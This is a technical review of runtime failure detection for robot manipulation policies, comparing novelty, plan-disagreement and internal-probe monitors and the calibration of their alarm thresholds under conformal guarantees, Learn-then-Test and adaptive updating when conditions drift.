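No sensor directly detects that a task is going wrong, so monitors rely on indirect evidence. One kind is novelty, the difference between the current scene and those in successful episodes. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) measures novelty with two neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained to reproduce its outputs on data from successful episodes. Their outputs are similar for familiar scenes and differ more for unfamiliar ones, so the difference serves as the novelty score. But a policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene, such as one with a block of a different size, and an alarm there would be false.

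Disagreement between successive plans is another kind of evidence. Most current policies plan a short sequence of movements, execute the first part and then plan again, so each new plan overlaps with the unexecuted part of the last one. In a successful episode, the overlapping parts usually match. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, measure the mismatch in the gripper's planned positions. They divide it by the speed of the motion, because an error that is harmless in a fast reach can ruin a slow insertion. Plans also change occasionally in successful episodes, so they smooth the score over time, and only persistent disagreement raises it much. The score may miss an arm that is confidently doing the wrong thing, because its plans can agree perfectly.

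A monitor can also sample many plans for the same scene and measure how scattered they are. Römer and colleagues measure the scatter with entropy instead of variance. If a policy can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the variance between its plans is large even though each plan is sound. Entropy stays low as long as the plans form a few tight groups.

The last kind of evidence is the thousands of intermediate values that the policy's network computes as it turns an image into a movement. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) plotted these values for a vision-language-action model (VLA) on ten simulated tasks. Values from failing episodes gathered in one region regardless of task, while values from successful episodes stayed outside it. A small network can learn to recognize such a region, but it needs failed episodes to train on.

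### False alarms per step and per episode

A monitor computes a score at every step, so a low false-alarm rate per step can still mean a high rate per episode. For example, a designer could collect the scores from successful episodes and set the threshold at the value that only 1% of those scores exceed. If an episode had 500 steps and the steps were independent, only 0.7% of successful episodes (0.99 to the power of 500) would finish without a false alarm. Keeping the rate at 1% per episode would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.002% per step, or one step in 50,000.

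Real steps are not independent, because a high score will probably still be high a moment later. If 500 steps behaved like 25 independent ones, about 22% of successful episodes would raise a false alarm. The designer rarely knows the equivalent number of independent steps, but can set the threshold without it.

The solution is to calibrate on the worst value in each episode, as KnowNo does for tasks with several decisions. The designer applies the conformal recipe to the highest score of each successful episode. This limits the chance that a new successful episode ever crosses the threshold, no matter how its steps depend on each other. Researchers call this max-conformal calibration.

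### FAIL-Detect and its time-varying threshold

Max-conformal calibration gives one constant threshold for the whole episode. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced FAIL-Detect, which uses a threshold that changes from step to step but still limits false alarms per episode.

1. Train a score on the human demonstrations that taught the policy, all of which are successes.
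2. Run the policy, keep the successful episodes and split them into two groups.
3. In group A, compute the average score at each step and the spread of the scores around it.
4. For each episode in group B, find the furthest that its score rises above the average at any step, measured in units of that step's spread.
5. Choose a multiple h that at least a share 1 − α of the episodes in group B stay within, where α is the tolerated false-alarm rate.
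6. Set the threshold at each step to the average plus h times the spread.

Step 4 gives one number per episode, so the limit applies to the whole episode. For one simulated task, placing a square nut on a peg, Xu and colleagues used 269 successful episodes for the averages and 629 for h.

FAIL-Detect accepts any score, and Xu and colleagues compared nine. A novelty score they developed was the most consistent. It uses a network trained to convert observations from successful demonstrations into noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. Unfamiliar observations tend to become larger noise than familiar ones, so the size of the noise serves as the score. Computing it took about 0.04 seconds per step. STAC, an earlier method that samples 256 plans at each step and compares them with the previous batch, took 1.45 seconds, which was too slow for their real arms.

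They tested the monitors on four simulated tasks and on a pair of real arms that folded a towel or wiped up a spill. Their accuracy measure averages the share of failures detected and the share of successful episodes without an alarm, so guessing would give 50%. The best-performing score in each setting had an average accuracy of about 75% in simulation and 74% on the real arms. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because a designer has to choose a score before seeing which one does best. In the examples they show, the alarms coincided with visible events, such as the nut slipping out of the gripper.

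The thresholds were less reliable when the scene changed on the real arms. In simulation, Xu and colleagues moved the camera up by 10 cm partway through an episode, and the thresholds calibrated under ordinary conditions still worked well. On the real arms, the researchers crumpled the towel beforehand or replaced it with a green one, and some monitors using the original thresholds flagged every episode, including the successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps ought to count as failures, but an operator who only wants the towel folded would still consider those alarms false.

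Recalibrating on successes from the new conditions helped, but there were few of them. For the spill task, h came from 10 episodes, too few for any finite threshold to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%.

### When to use a constant threshold

Suppose that in successful episodes the score averages 2 with a spread of 1 while the arm reaches for a part, and 10 with a spread of 3 while it inserts the part. With h at 2, the time-varying threshold is 4 during the reach and 16 during the insertion. A constant threshold would have to be about 16 to let successful insertions pass. If the arm drops the part during the reach and the score jumps to 7, only the time-varying threshold raises an alarm.

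Suppose an arm works faster than usual and starts inserting the part at a step when the arm is still reaching in most episodes. Its score of 10 is normal for an insertion, but the time-varying threshold at that step is still 4, so the monitor raises a false alarm that the constant threshold would avoid. A time-varying threshold works only if the time step is a good indicator of the stage of the task. Seligmann and colleagues chose a constant threshold because their episodes varied widely in length, for example in a task with a drawer.

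Three comparisons on identical scores support this account. In the first, Xu and colleagues replaced STAC's constant threshold with a time-varying one. Detection became faster in all eight simulated settings, while accuracy improved in five but fell in three. On the nut task, successful episodes lasted 151 steps on average. The constant threshold raised its alarms at step 352 on average, and the time-varying one at step 119. STAC adds up its score over the episode, so a constant threshold has to exceed the final total of a successful episode, and a failing episode takes a long time to reach that threshold.

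The other two comparisons appear in the table. Römer and colleagues tested FIPER, which monitors novelty and scattered plans, on five tasks, calibrating it separately for each. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues calibrated their monitor, VLA-TuG, on more than 150 simulated tasks at once (*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, 2026). The FIPER figures are averages over false-alarm targets from 1% to 10%, and the VLA-TuG figures are for a 20% target. For VLA-TuG, only alarms before the failure count as detections.

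| Monitor | Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | Constant | 59% | 13% |
| | Time-varying, limited per episode | 72% | 16% |
| | Time-varying, limited per step | 92% | 35% |
| VLA-TuG | Constant | 73% | 19% |
| | Time-varying, limited per episode | 54% | 18% |

The time-varying threshold did better when each task had its own calibration, and the constant one when many tasks shared a calibration. A likely reason is that the fiftieth step of pressing a button has little in common with the fiftieth step of stacking objects, so an average over both is a poor standard for either. A time-varying threshold therefore suits a single task with regular timing, or a score that accumulates, while a constant threshold suits a mixture of tasks, or a task whose length varies a lot.

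FIPER's per-step threshold illustrates the previous section's arithmetic. It caught 92% of failures but flagged 35% of successful episodes, and it has no guarantee on false alarms over a whole episode. Römer and colleagues still rated it best on a measure that rewards early alarms. Choosing it may be sensible if a pause causes little disruption. FIPER's other false-alarm rates also exceed their targets, probably because the tests included successful episodes in altered scenes, which the calibration did not cover.

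A designer with two scores must also decide whether an alarm requires both. FIPER requires both, which preserves the guarantee because the combined alarm can never sound more often than either one alone. VLA-FAIL combines disagreement between plans with a novelty score, and either can raise the alarm. Under this kind of rule, two scores with a 5% limit each could together flag up to 10% of successful episodes. When Römer and colleagues changed FIPER to let either score raise the alarm, with constant thresholds, the detection rate rose from 59% to 93% and the false-alarm rate from 13% to 57%. They suggest this version for cases where a failure could endanger people or damage expensive equipment.

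### SAFE and tasks the monitor has never seen

FAIL-Detect's most consistent score measures unfamiliarity. This is a problem for a VLA, which is meant to follow new instructions in new places and so normally encounters unfamiliar scenes. Gu and colleagues designed SAFE to recognize failure itself, using both failed and successful episodes.

Gu and colleagues ran several VLAs, including OpenVLA, on a range of tasks and labelled each episode a success or a failure, without marking when the failed ones went wrong. At each step, SAFE takes the values from the last layer of the VLA's network, just before they become a movement, and feeds them to a small network of one or two layers. One version gives each step a score between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores. Another has a memory of earlier steps and produces a single score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score up at every step of a failed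 episode and down at every step of a successful one. Gu and colleagues then compute a time-varying threshold with FAIL-Detect's recipe. The monitor adds less than a millisecond to each step.

They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the scores separate failures from successes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC covers every possible threshold, it doesn't show how well an alarm set at a particular threshold works.

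On simulated tasks outside its training set, the better version of SAFE averaged 0.78. The best alternative, which measures distances between the same internal values, averaged 0.74, and FAIL-Detect's novelty score, adapted to those values, averaged 0.71. On a real arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, SAFE reached 0.87 on tasks from its training set but only 0.64 on new ones. No other monitor beat that 0.64, which is still a weak basis for stopping a robot.

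The threshold also carried over imperfectly to new tasks. Gu and colleagues had calibrated it on familiar ones, which breaks the assumption that calibration and test data are exchangeable. On three of the five benchmarks, SAFE raised more false alarms than the target allowed.

Monitors like these can also score well just because failing episodes last longer. The simulator in some of the tests ends an episode as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing episode run to the time limit, so a monitor that only counted steps would separate failures from successes perfectly. When Gu and colleagues computed AUROC, they avoided this by cutting every episode to the length of the shortest one for its task. Römer and colleagues found a similar problem with scores summed over a whole episode, which detected failures late and mostly because of the episodes' length. FIPER therefore sums its scores over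 a short window of recent steps.

An early alarm can be hard to interpret too. On one benchmark, SAFE had flagged 40% of the failures after just one step, before the arm could have made any visible mistake. The policy's internal values probably reflect that the starting scene is one where it tends to fail. Such an alarm is useful to an operator who can rearrange the scene or choose another robot, but it does not show that the monitor can detect a slip as it happens.

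### A high AUROC and frequent warnings

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) show that a good AUROC can be a poor guide to the number of alarms. They ran OpenVLA on five simulated tasks and covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced its successes from 57 in 100 episodes to 17. They recorded the activity of one layer of the network at each step and used the recordings to fit a probe, a simple statistical model that estimates whether a step falls shortly before a failure.

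The best probe had an AUROC of 0.972, calculated by comparing steps rather than episodes. It gave a step from the last 15 before a failure a higher score than a step from elsewhere in a failed episode 97.2% of the time. A score based on how much the robot's actions varied under small changes to the image had an AUROC of 0.496, which is no better than chance.

Mahato and Ren then set a threshold at the 95th percentile of the step scores from clean episodes, in which they left the camera image unaltered. A warning started after two consecutive steps above the threshold and lasted three steps, and no new warning could start for five steps after that. Even with these precautions, the probe raised 3.32 warnings per clean episode.

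The threshold accounts for much of this. Warnings were active for 2.63% of steps, which at three steps per warning implies episodes of about 380 steps. By definition, 5% of steps, or about 19 per episode, exceed a 95th-percentile threshold, however good the probe is. The rules about consecutive steps and waiting times reduced these 19 crossings to about three warnings. A threshold based on the highest score in each successful episode would have produced far fewer warnings, but the study does not report how many failures it would have caught.

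Some of the 3.32 warnings may have been correct, because "clean" describes the image, not the outcome, and OpenVLA failed in 43 of 100 clean episodes in the main test. Mahato and Ren also computed the threshold from the same episodes in which they counted the warnings, so they describe the result as a calibration check rather than an estimate of the false-alarm rate.

The AUROC needs similar caution, for reasons Mahato and Ren acknowledge. They fitted and tested the probe on separate runs that shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the test episodes nearly repeated the training episodes. They fitted it to the last 20 steps before a failure but tested it on the last 15. Automatic rules, which nobody checked by hand, determined when each failure occurred. The study covers one version of OpenVLA and three of its 32 layers. When they applied the probe to a shaking camera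 image without refitting it, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

The comparison within failed episodes tests whether the probe can detect when a failing episode is about to go wrong, but not whether it can distinguish failing episodes from successful ones. An operator needs a probe that can do both. A probe that tracked only how far the task had progressed might do well in this comparison but be useless for telling the two kinds of episode apart.

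### Learn-then-Test and missed failures

FAIL-Detect, SAFE, FIPER and VLA-FAIL set their thresholds using only successful episodes, so they guarantee nothing about how many failures they miss. A monitor that never raised an alarm would meet any limit on false alarms while missing every failure. Podolinsky and colleagues argue that the detection rate matters more than the false alarm rate where a single failure could injure someone, and they designed VLA-TuG to provide a guarantee on both.

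Like SAFE, VLA-TuG reads the internal values of a VLA, mainly NVIDIA's GR00T, but its training uses only the part of each failed episode before the failure. After a robot drops a bowl, the policy's internal values reflect the bowl on the floor, and a monitor trained on them learns to recognize accidents that have already happened. On LIBERO-X, a collection of simulated tasks, three other ways of labelling failed episodes reduced early detection by 24% to 50% on average. This training requires the time of each failure, which Podolinsky and colleagues had Google's Gemini model estimate from video for about one cent per failed episode.

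They set the threshold with Learn-then-Test, a general procedure that treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test.

1. Choose a limit on false alarms, such as 20%, and a minimum share of failures to catch before they happen, such as 35%.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the successful calibration episodes that raise an alarm and the failed ones that raise none in time.
3. For each count, compute the probability of a result at least that good if the true rate were exactly at its limit. Keep the larger of the two probabilities.
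4. Accept the threshold if this probability is small enough.
5. Among the accepted thresholds, use the one that catches the most failures early. If there are none, return no threshold.

The cut-off in step 4 has to be strict because many thresholds are tested. Podolinsky and colleagues allow a 10% chance that at least one accepted threshold misses a target. They start at 40 points in a list of 181 thresholds, and from each point they move up the list until a threshold fails the test. Dividing the 10% among the 40 starting points gives a cut-off of 0.25%.

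Suppose the targets are at most 20% false alarms and at least 35% early detection. With 80 successful and 100 failed calibration episodes, about the number they used, a threshold can be certified only if it raises an alarm in at most 6 successes and catches at least 50 failures in time. Those observed rates, 7.5% and 50%, are well inside the targets. A 10% limit on false alarms would allow an alarm in only one of the 80 successes.

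Learn-then-Test often returned no threshold. Podolinsky and colleagues ran it 14 times on LIBERO-X with different divisions of the tasks. For each limit on false alarms, they report the highest early-detection target it certified in at least half of the runs. At a 10% limit, it certified nothing. At the other limits, it returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. Max-conformal calibration always returned a threshold. The last two columns give the share of runs in which the false-alarm limit held on new tasks. For Learn-then-Test, that share counts only certified runs.

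| False-alarm limit | Early-detection target | Runs certified | Limit held, Learn-then-Test | Limit held, max-conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 14% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% | 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% | 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% | 0% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% | 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% | 0% |

On familiar tasks, every certified run met both the false-alarm limit and the early-detection target. No guarantee applies on new tasks, but 40% to 86% of certified runs still met the false-alarm limit, and 57% to 90% met the early-detection target. With max-conformal calibration, at most 21% of runs on new tasks met the false-alarm limit.

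The gap between the last two columns overstates the advantage of Learn-then-Test. Its figures leave out the runs where it returned no threshold, which were probably the harder ones, and its thresholds have a built-in margin. With a 20% limit, it produced 15.5% false alarms on new tasks and caught 37% of failures early. Max-conformal calibration with a 10% limit produced almost the same results, 15.6% and 35%, so a designer could get much of the same protection by using max-conformal calibration with a stricter limit than the task requires. These percentages are rough because the 14 runs cover only ten different sets of new tasks.

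On familiar tasks with a 20% limit, max-conformal calibration had an average false-alarm rate of 19%, consistent with its theoretical guarantee. It still exceeded the limit in 43% of runs because that guarantee, like the one for KnowNo's simpler cut-off, holds only on average. Learn-then-Test needs the margin because it gives a 90% assurance for each calibration set.

### How much the second guarantee adds

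A designer can also put a limit on false alarms and a minimum detection rate into the formula for positive predictive value to get a lower bound on the share of alarms that are true. For VLA-TuG, this bound was between 58% and 71%, depending on the targets. It held in every certified run on familiar tasks and in 70% to 100% of certified runs on new ones.

These figures depend heavily on how often the robot fails. About 58% of the LIBERO-X episodes were failures, so about 58% of random alarms would be correct. The lowest bound, from a 15% limit on false alarms and a 15% target for early detection, is no better than that. The highest, 71%, comes from a 20% limit on false alarms and 35% early detection. With the same two rates, the bound would fall to about 8% for a robot that fails in 5% of episodes and to under 2% for one that fails in 1%. The actual share of true alarms would be higher than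 the bound, as it was in the tests, but most alarms from such a monitor on a reliable robot would probably still be false.

The guarantee on missed failures is also modest. With a target of 35%, the monitor can still miss up to 65% of failures or catch them too late. Raising the target to 65% meant accepting false alarms in up to half of all successful episodes.

Most designers have, for good reason, not offered such a guarantee. Xu et al. and Römer et al. avoided using failed episodes because collecting them can damage the robot and its surroundings, and because the possible failures are too varied to list. A guarantee based on failed episodes covers only failures like those in the calibration set. If the set consists of missed grasps and dropped bowls, the guarantee doesn't cover a loose camera or a child's hand in the workspace. Successful episodes tend to resemble each other more, so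 a limit on false alarms based on them is more reliable, at least until conditions change.

A team can also measure the detection rate of a monitor that has no guarantee. If a monitor with a fixed threshold catches 72 of 100 failures that the team did not use to design it, the team can be 95% sure that it catches at least about 64% of failures of that kind. Learn-then-Test is useful when the team wants to choose the threshold and guarantee its performance with the same data. A team with enough episodes can instead choose the threshold on one set and test it on another.

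It may be hard to collect enough episodes on a real robot. Podolinsky and colleagues recorded 399 episodes on a real arm, but splitting them for training and testing left only 12 to 14 successes in each calibration set. With their cut-off of 0.25%, certifying a 20% limit on false alarms takes at least 27 successes with no alarms, and a 1% limit takes about 600. They therefore tested the guarantees only in simulation. On the real arm, they demonstrated the monitor with a few examples, such as pausing before a missed grasp and moving the gripper towards a mushroom, but did not measure how often such corrections work.

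The objection to one-sided guarantees still matters for how people read them. "At most 5% false alarms" limits how often a monitor interrupts good work, but a buyer could easily mistake it for a statement about safety. A supplier should also report the measured detection rate, the kinds of failure tested, and how long before the failure the alarms came. A monitor that catches half of failures in time may be well worth having if a failure means a dropped cup. But if the arm could strike a person, a monitor using even VLA-TuG's certified thresholds would miss too many failures to be the main protection.

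## Monitors left unchanged while conditions change

A guarantee like VLA-TuG's or FAIL-Detect's covers the robot, policy and surroundings in which a team recorded its calibration episodes. After deployment, someone bumps a camera, the gripper pads wear smooth, the light changes with the season and the team updates the policy, but the monitor usually stays the same. As a result, the stated and observed rates gradually diverge, which is called calibration drift. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) name changing surroundings, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as causes, and warn that a fixed threshold may then misestimate the error rate. SAFE's extra false alarms on unseen tasks had a similar cause, although the change in conditions was sudden.

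### Misplaced thresholds and lost rankings

Suppose the failure score peaks between 0.1 and 0.3 in successful episodes and between 0.5 and 0.7 in failing ones, so a threshold of 0.4 separates them. If dimmer light adds 0.25 to every score, most successes will cross that threshold, but raising it to 0.65 will separate the two groups again. If a bumped camera instead makes the score peak anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 in both kinds of episode, no threshold will separate them. AUROC distinguishes the two cases because it depends only on the order of the scores. It stays at 1 under the dimmer light and falls to about 0.5 with the bumped camera.

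Both kinds of damage appear in a simulation study by Lee and Har (2026), *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They computed constant thresholds from successful episodes under ordinary conditions, 50 for each group of tasks, with a 5% limit on false alarms. They then applied the thresholds unchanged to 12 altered sets of tasks, with 500 episodes in each. The alterations moved the objects, changed the surroundings or changed the objects' appearance. They chose constant thresholds because such changes also alter how fast the robot works.

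The table compares two of the five scores Lee and Har tested. One is a novelty score, the distance between the policy's internal values and the nearest cluster of values from successful episodes. The other, their own, measures how much the policy and four copies of it disagree about the next movements, after small random changes to each copy's weights. If the training data make clear what to do in a scene, slightly different versions of the policy should agree. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successes without an alarm.

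| Altered tasks | Score | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spatial" tasks, new surroundings | Novelty | 0.948 | 68% |
| | Perturbation | 0.823 | 73% |
| "Object" tasks, new positions | Novelty | 0.369 | 50% |
| | Perturbation | 0.640 | 61% |
| Average of all 12 sets | Novelty | 0.625 | 57% |
| | Perturbation | 0.866 | 76% |

In the first row, the novelty score separates successful from failed episodes very well, but the threshold is poorly set. If the scores of successes and failures had bell-shaped distributions of equal width, the best threshold for an AUROC of 0.948 would give a balanced accuracy of about 87%. The alarms came late, on average 70% of the way through the failed episodes, so the threshold was probably too high and missed most failures. A few dozen successful episodes in the new surroundings would be enough to compute a better threshold.

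They would not help in the third row, where an AUROC of 0.369 means that successful episodes usually scored higher than failing ones, and a balanced accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. *EqC* (2026) and Lee and Har both point out a known weakness of novelty scores, which is that a policy can succeed in an unfamiliar scene. Yet novelty did best in Lee and Har's test on a real arm, where the robot had to pick up a black cup instead of a green one. The novelty score based on two neural networks, which Römer and colleagues also use, reached an AUROC of 0.948 and a balanced accuracy of 91%, compared with 0.862 and 83% for perturbation. With only one task and one change, unfamiliarity may have been a better sign of failure. A designer therefore can't tell from the type of score alone whether it will still rank failing episodes above successful ones after conditions change.

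In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested the two repairs separately. They collected extra episodes with distracting objects, clutter or reworded instructions, and added them to SAFE's data either to retrain the score or to recompute the threshold. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are true with the share of failures caught, and averaged it over nine target false-alarm rates. On a real arm run by the VLA π0, retraining the score raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.58, while recomputing the threshold raised it only to 0.45. Retraining also helped more in their other three settings, which suggests that damage to the ranking mattered more than the outdated threshold. Neither repair produced a useful monitor for π0. About 58% of its episodes failed, so an alarm in every episode would have scored 0.73.

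### Refitting the last layer

SAFECAST prepares a monitor for changes that its designers foresee. The alternative is to keep adjusting the monitor after deployment based on whether each episode succeeded, which is normally the only fact a team learns about every episode. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called SFF that does this with one mechanism for the ranking and another for the threshold.

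SFF begins as an ordinary monitor. A small network converts the policy's internal values into 128 features, and its last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to give the failure score. Jadhav and colleagues leave the rest of the network fixed and refit only the last layer after each episode. They also give that layer a constant and the fraction of the time limit that has passed, which makes 130 weights. The new weights are those that minimize

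**the sum over past episodes of the average squared error + a × the squared distance from the original weights**

The error at each step is the difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for failure and 0 for success. Averaging within each episode prevents long failures from counting more than short successes. The number *a* controls how strongly the fit keeps the new weights close to the original ones, so SFF ranks episodes almost exactly as the original monitor did when it has few outcomes to fit. The full formula also discounts old episodes slightly, but removing the discount made almost no difference. A refit takes a few milliseconds on a small robot computer, and SFF stores only running sums, so its memory use doesn't grow.

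In simulation, Jadhav and colleagues ran a VLA called SmolVLA through long streams of episodes. Each stream started with 200 episodes under ordinary conditions, 140 to train the network and 60 to set the threshold. Blocks of 60 episodes followed, each with one condition, and nothing told the monitor when a block began. In most of the test suites, the conditions were:

- light dimmed to between half and about an eighth of its normal level
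- objects recoloured red or dark
- a camera moved by 2 to 5 cm and turned by 2 to 5 degrees
- wear, meaning slippery gripper fingers or an arm that makes only 70% of each commanded movement
- dim light and recoloured objects together
- recoloured walls, as a change that should do no harm

The policy failed in 12% to 26% of ordinary episodes, 27% to 58% of episodes with a single harmful change, and 45% to 78% of episodes where both the light and the objects changed.

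SFF ranked failures better than the frozen monitor (the same monitor without refitting) on four of five test suites. Its AUROC was modestly higher, by 0.02 to 0.05, measured from the 21st episode after each change. There was no clear difference on the fifth suite, which used a policy that Jadhav and colleagues had fine-tuned themselves. Other scores sometimes did better than SFF. A novelty score reached 0.805 on one suite, compared with 0.748 for SFF, but 0.663 on another, compared with 0.736 for SFF.

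### Recorded runs on real arms

The real-robot test used 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on SO-101 arms, on tasks that included stacking blocks and unclipping a cable. A person had judged whether each run succeeded. Jadhav and colleagues fed the recorded camera images back through the policy that had controlled the arm to recompute the policy's internal values at each decision. They then arranged the runs into streams. Each stream began with 15 runs of one task, 10 to fit the monitor and 5 to calibrate it, followed by the remaining runs of that task. It then switched without warning to another task or, in two cases, to another version of the same policy. Because each task had its own fine-tuned policy, switching tasks also changed the network whose internal values the monitor used.

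The table gives the AUROC for each VLA, comparing failures only with successes of the same task.

| VLA | Frozen, before switch | Frozen, after switch | SFF, before switch | SFF, after switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.565 | 0.492 | 0.549 | 0.656 |
| π0.5 | 0.723 | 0.552 | 0.637 | 0.616 |
| π0 | 0.582 | 0.581 | 0.501 | 0.688 |
| MolmoAct 2 | 0.608 | 0.517 | 0.552 | 0.666 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.536 | 0.56 | 0.656 |

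The frozen monitor's average fell from 0.62 to 0.536, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing, and changing the threshold could not have reversed that fall. The monitor was also weak from the start because it had only 10 runs to learn from. For π0, the average did not fall, so SFF's gain there came from improving a poor monitor rather than from correcting drift. An average of 0.656 still means that when a failing run is compared with a successful one, the failing run ranks lower about a third of the time.

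SFF takes time to help after a switch. In the first 10 runs, both monitors averaged 0.53, but in runs 21 to 30, SFF averaged 0.71 and the frozen monitor 0.51. Before any switch, refitting lowered the average from 0.62 to 0.56, because a handful of new outcomes added more noise than information. A team that changes its robot's task once a year may therefore do better to keep the monitor frozen and recalibrate it after the change.

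Such a team would know the date of the change, so the frozen monitor is too weak a baseline. Jadhav and colleagues also tested a monitor that restarts exactly when the task switches and trains on the new task's runs. It averaged 0.613, and SFF's advantage over it was about 0.04. In simulation, a monitor that reset itself whenever a statistical test detected a change did worse than the frozen one on every suite. On the suite they used to design SFF, the test typically detected the change 17 episodes late, and each reset discards everything the monitor has learned from earlier outcomes.

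### A threshold that moves after each success

Refitting the last layer also changes the scale of the scores, so the threshold has to follow. Jadhav and colleagues limit each episode's peak score to the range from 0 to 1 and move the threshold after each successful episode. With a step of 0.05 and a target false-alarm rate of 10%, the rule is

**new threshold = old threshold + 0.05 × (A − 0.10)**

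where A is 1 if the alarm went off during the successful episode and 0 if it didn't. A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, and a quiet success lowers it by 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. Nine quiet successes cancel one false alarm, so the threshold stops drifting only when one success in ten raises an alarm.

The guarantee follows from adding up the steps. After N successes with F false alarms, the threshold has moved by a total of 0.05 × (F − 0.10N). It can't move far. Above 1, no score can cross it, so every success lowers it, and below 0, every success crosses it and raises it. The total movement is therefore at most 1.05, counting a small overshoot, and dividing by 0.05N gives

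**|F/N − 0.10| ≤ 21/N**

After 1,000 successes, the false-alarm rate is within about 2 percentage points of the target. After 100, the bound is 21 points, which is almost no guarantee. The bound doesn't assume exchangeability, so it holds however the conditions change, even while the score itself is changing. But it applies to the average since the start, so a year with few false alarms can offset a month with many. Like other limits on false alarms, it doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches any given share of failures.

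The rule is a form of adaptive conformal inference. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the method for predictions about data that arrive one case at a time. The original method adjusts the error rate used in the conformal calculation rather than the threshold, lowering that rate after each miss and raising it slightly after each hit. In a test on stock-market volatility, the adaptive version stayed near its 90% target for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while a version without the adjustment missed the target badly.

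A larger step adapts faster but makes the threshold vary more by chance. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005, a tenth of Jadhav and colleagues' step. With that value and a 10% target, their version of the bound is 181/T after T cases. A stock market produces a new outcome every trading day for decades, but a robot can't wait that long because it may meet new conditions after 60 episodes.

### Why failures must not move the threshold

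An alarm in a failing episode is correct, so it gives no reason to raise the threshold. If the rule also adjusted the threshold after failed episodes, it would limit alarms to 10% of all episodes. If 40% of episodes failed, even a perfect monitor could then flag at most a quarter of the failures.

Jadhav and colleagues measured the effect on the suite they had used to design SFF. When the threshold moved only after successes, the false-alarm rate was 8.2% and the monitor flagged 94% of failing episodes before they ended. When it moved after every episode, the rates fell to 0.5% and 29%. If a third of the episodes fail, these lower rates produce alarms in about 10% of all episodes (0.33 × 29% + 0.67 × 0.5%). The rule was meeting its target for alarms across all episodes, when the target was meant for false alarms in successful ones.

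The 94% includes very late alarms, which SFF could raise from the elapsed time alone. A fairer count includes only alarms raised within the duration of the shortest successful episode of the same task. By that measure, on a suite of ten long tasks, SFF caught 48% of failures and raised early false alarms in 7.3% of successes. The frozen monitor caught 39% of failures, with early false alarms in 9.0% of successes. Both used the same rule to set the threshold, so the difference in failures caught comes mainly from the ranking.

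The overall false-alarm rate stayed between 8.2% and 8.9% on all the simulated suites, but it was higher when two drifts coincided. With dim light and recoloured objects together, SFF raised false alarms in 19% to 37% of successes, compared with 14% to 28% for the frozen monitor. Jadhav and colleagues attribute the excess to the large number of failures. The threshold adapts more slowly when more episodes fail. In the worst suite, 78% of such episodes failed, so a block of 60 contained only about 13 successes. If 4 of the 13 raise a false alarm, the threshold rises by only 4 × 0.045 − 9 × 0.005 = 0.135 over the whole block. SFF also refits its last layer to outcomes that are mostly failures, which probably pushes every score up.

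The recorded runs on real robot arms provide no evidence about false alarms. A conformal threshold that limits false alarms to 10% needs at least nine successful runs for calibration, but each stream had only five calibration runs. Jadhav and colleagues set the limit at 50% instead and report no false-alarm rate.

### Feedback from operators

A person who responds to alarms can also tell the system when it was wrong. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv et al., 2025) describes a system in which several robots share a pool of human operators. The monitor measures how far the policy's internal values in the current episode are from the closest human demonstration, matching whole sequences so that a brief oddity has little effect. An alarm puts the robot in a queue for the next free operator. The threshold is a percentile of the scores of successful episodes, and the system changes the percentile after each missed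 failure and each false alarm.

ARMADA's published results don't show how well this adjustment works under drift. In each round of tests, Yu and colleagues ran 30 episodes to set the threshold, froze it, and measured the monitor on 30 more. The monitor's balanced accuracy of nearly 95% on four real tasks, such as folding a towel, therefore reflects a fixed threshold soon after calibration. They did recalibrate each time they retrained the policy, as Yuan and colleagues do.

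*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) presents ConformalDAgger, a system that adjusts the score and keeps the threshold fixed. The robot predicts its next movement and puts a margin around it. The margin grows if an expert then demonstrates a movement outside it, and shrinks a little if the movement falls inside. The robot asks for help when the score, which is the total size of the margins, exceeds the threshold. Zhao and colleagues tuned this threshold by hand to 0.06 in simulation and 0.07 on a real arm.

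The expert demonstrates only some of the steps, so Zhao and colleagues divide each update by the probability of seeing a demonstration. If that probability is 20%, each observed miss counts five times to make up for unobserved misses. In one simulation, the expert began placing a cup in a new spot. The share of steps with expert input rose from about 20% to 60% in the first round after the change, compared with about 30% for an earlier method based on disagreement between several policies. The extra questions helped the robot learn the new spot sooner. When the robot's starting position changed instead, ConformalDAgger did about as well as the earlier methods. It is therefore most useful when the expert's wishes change, and its margins measure agreement with the expert, not success at the task.

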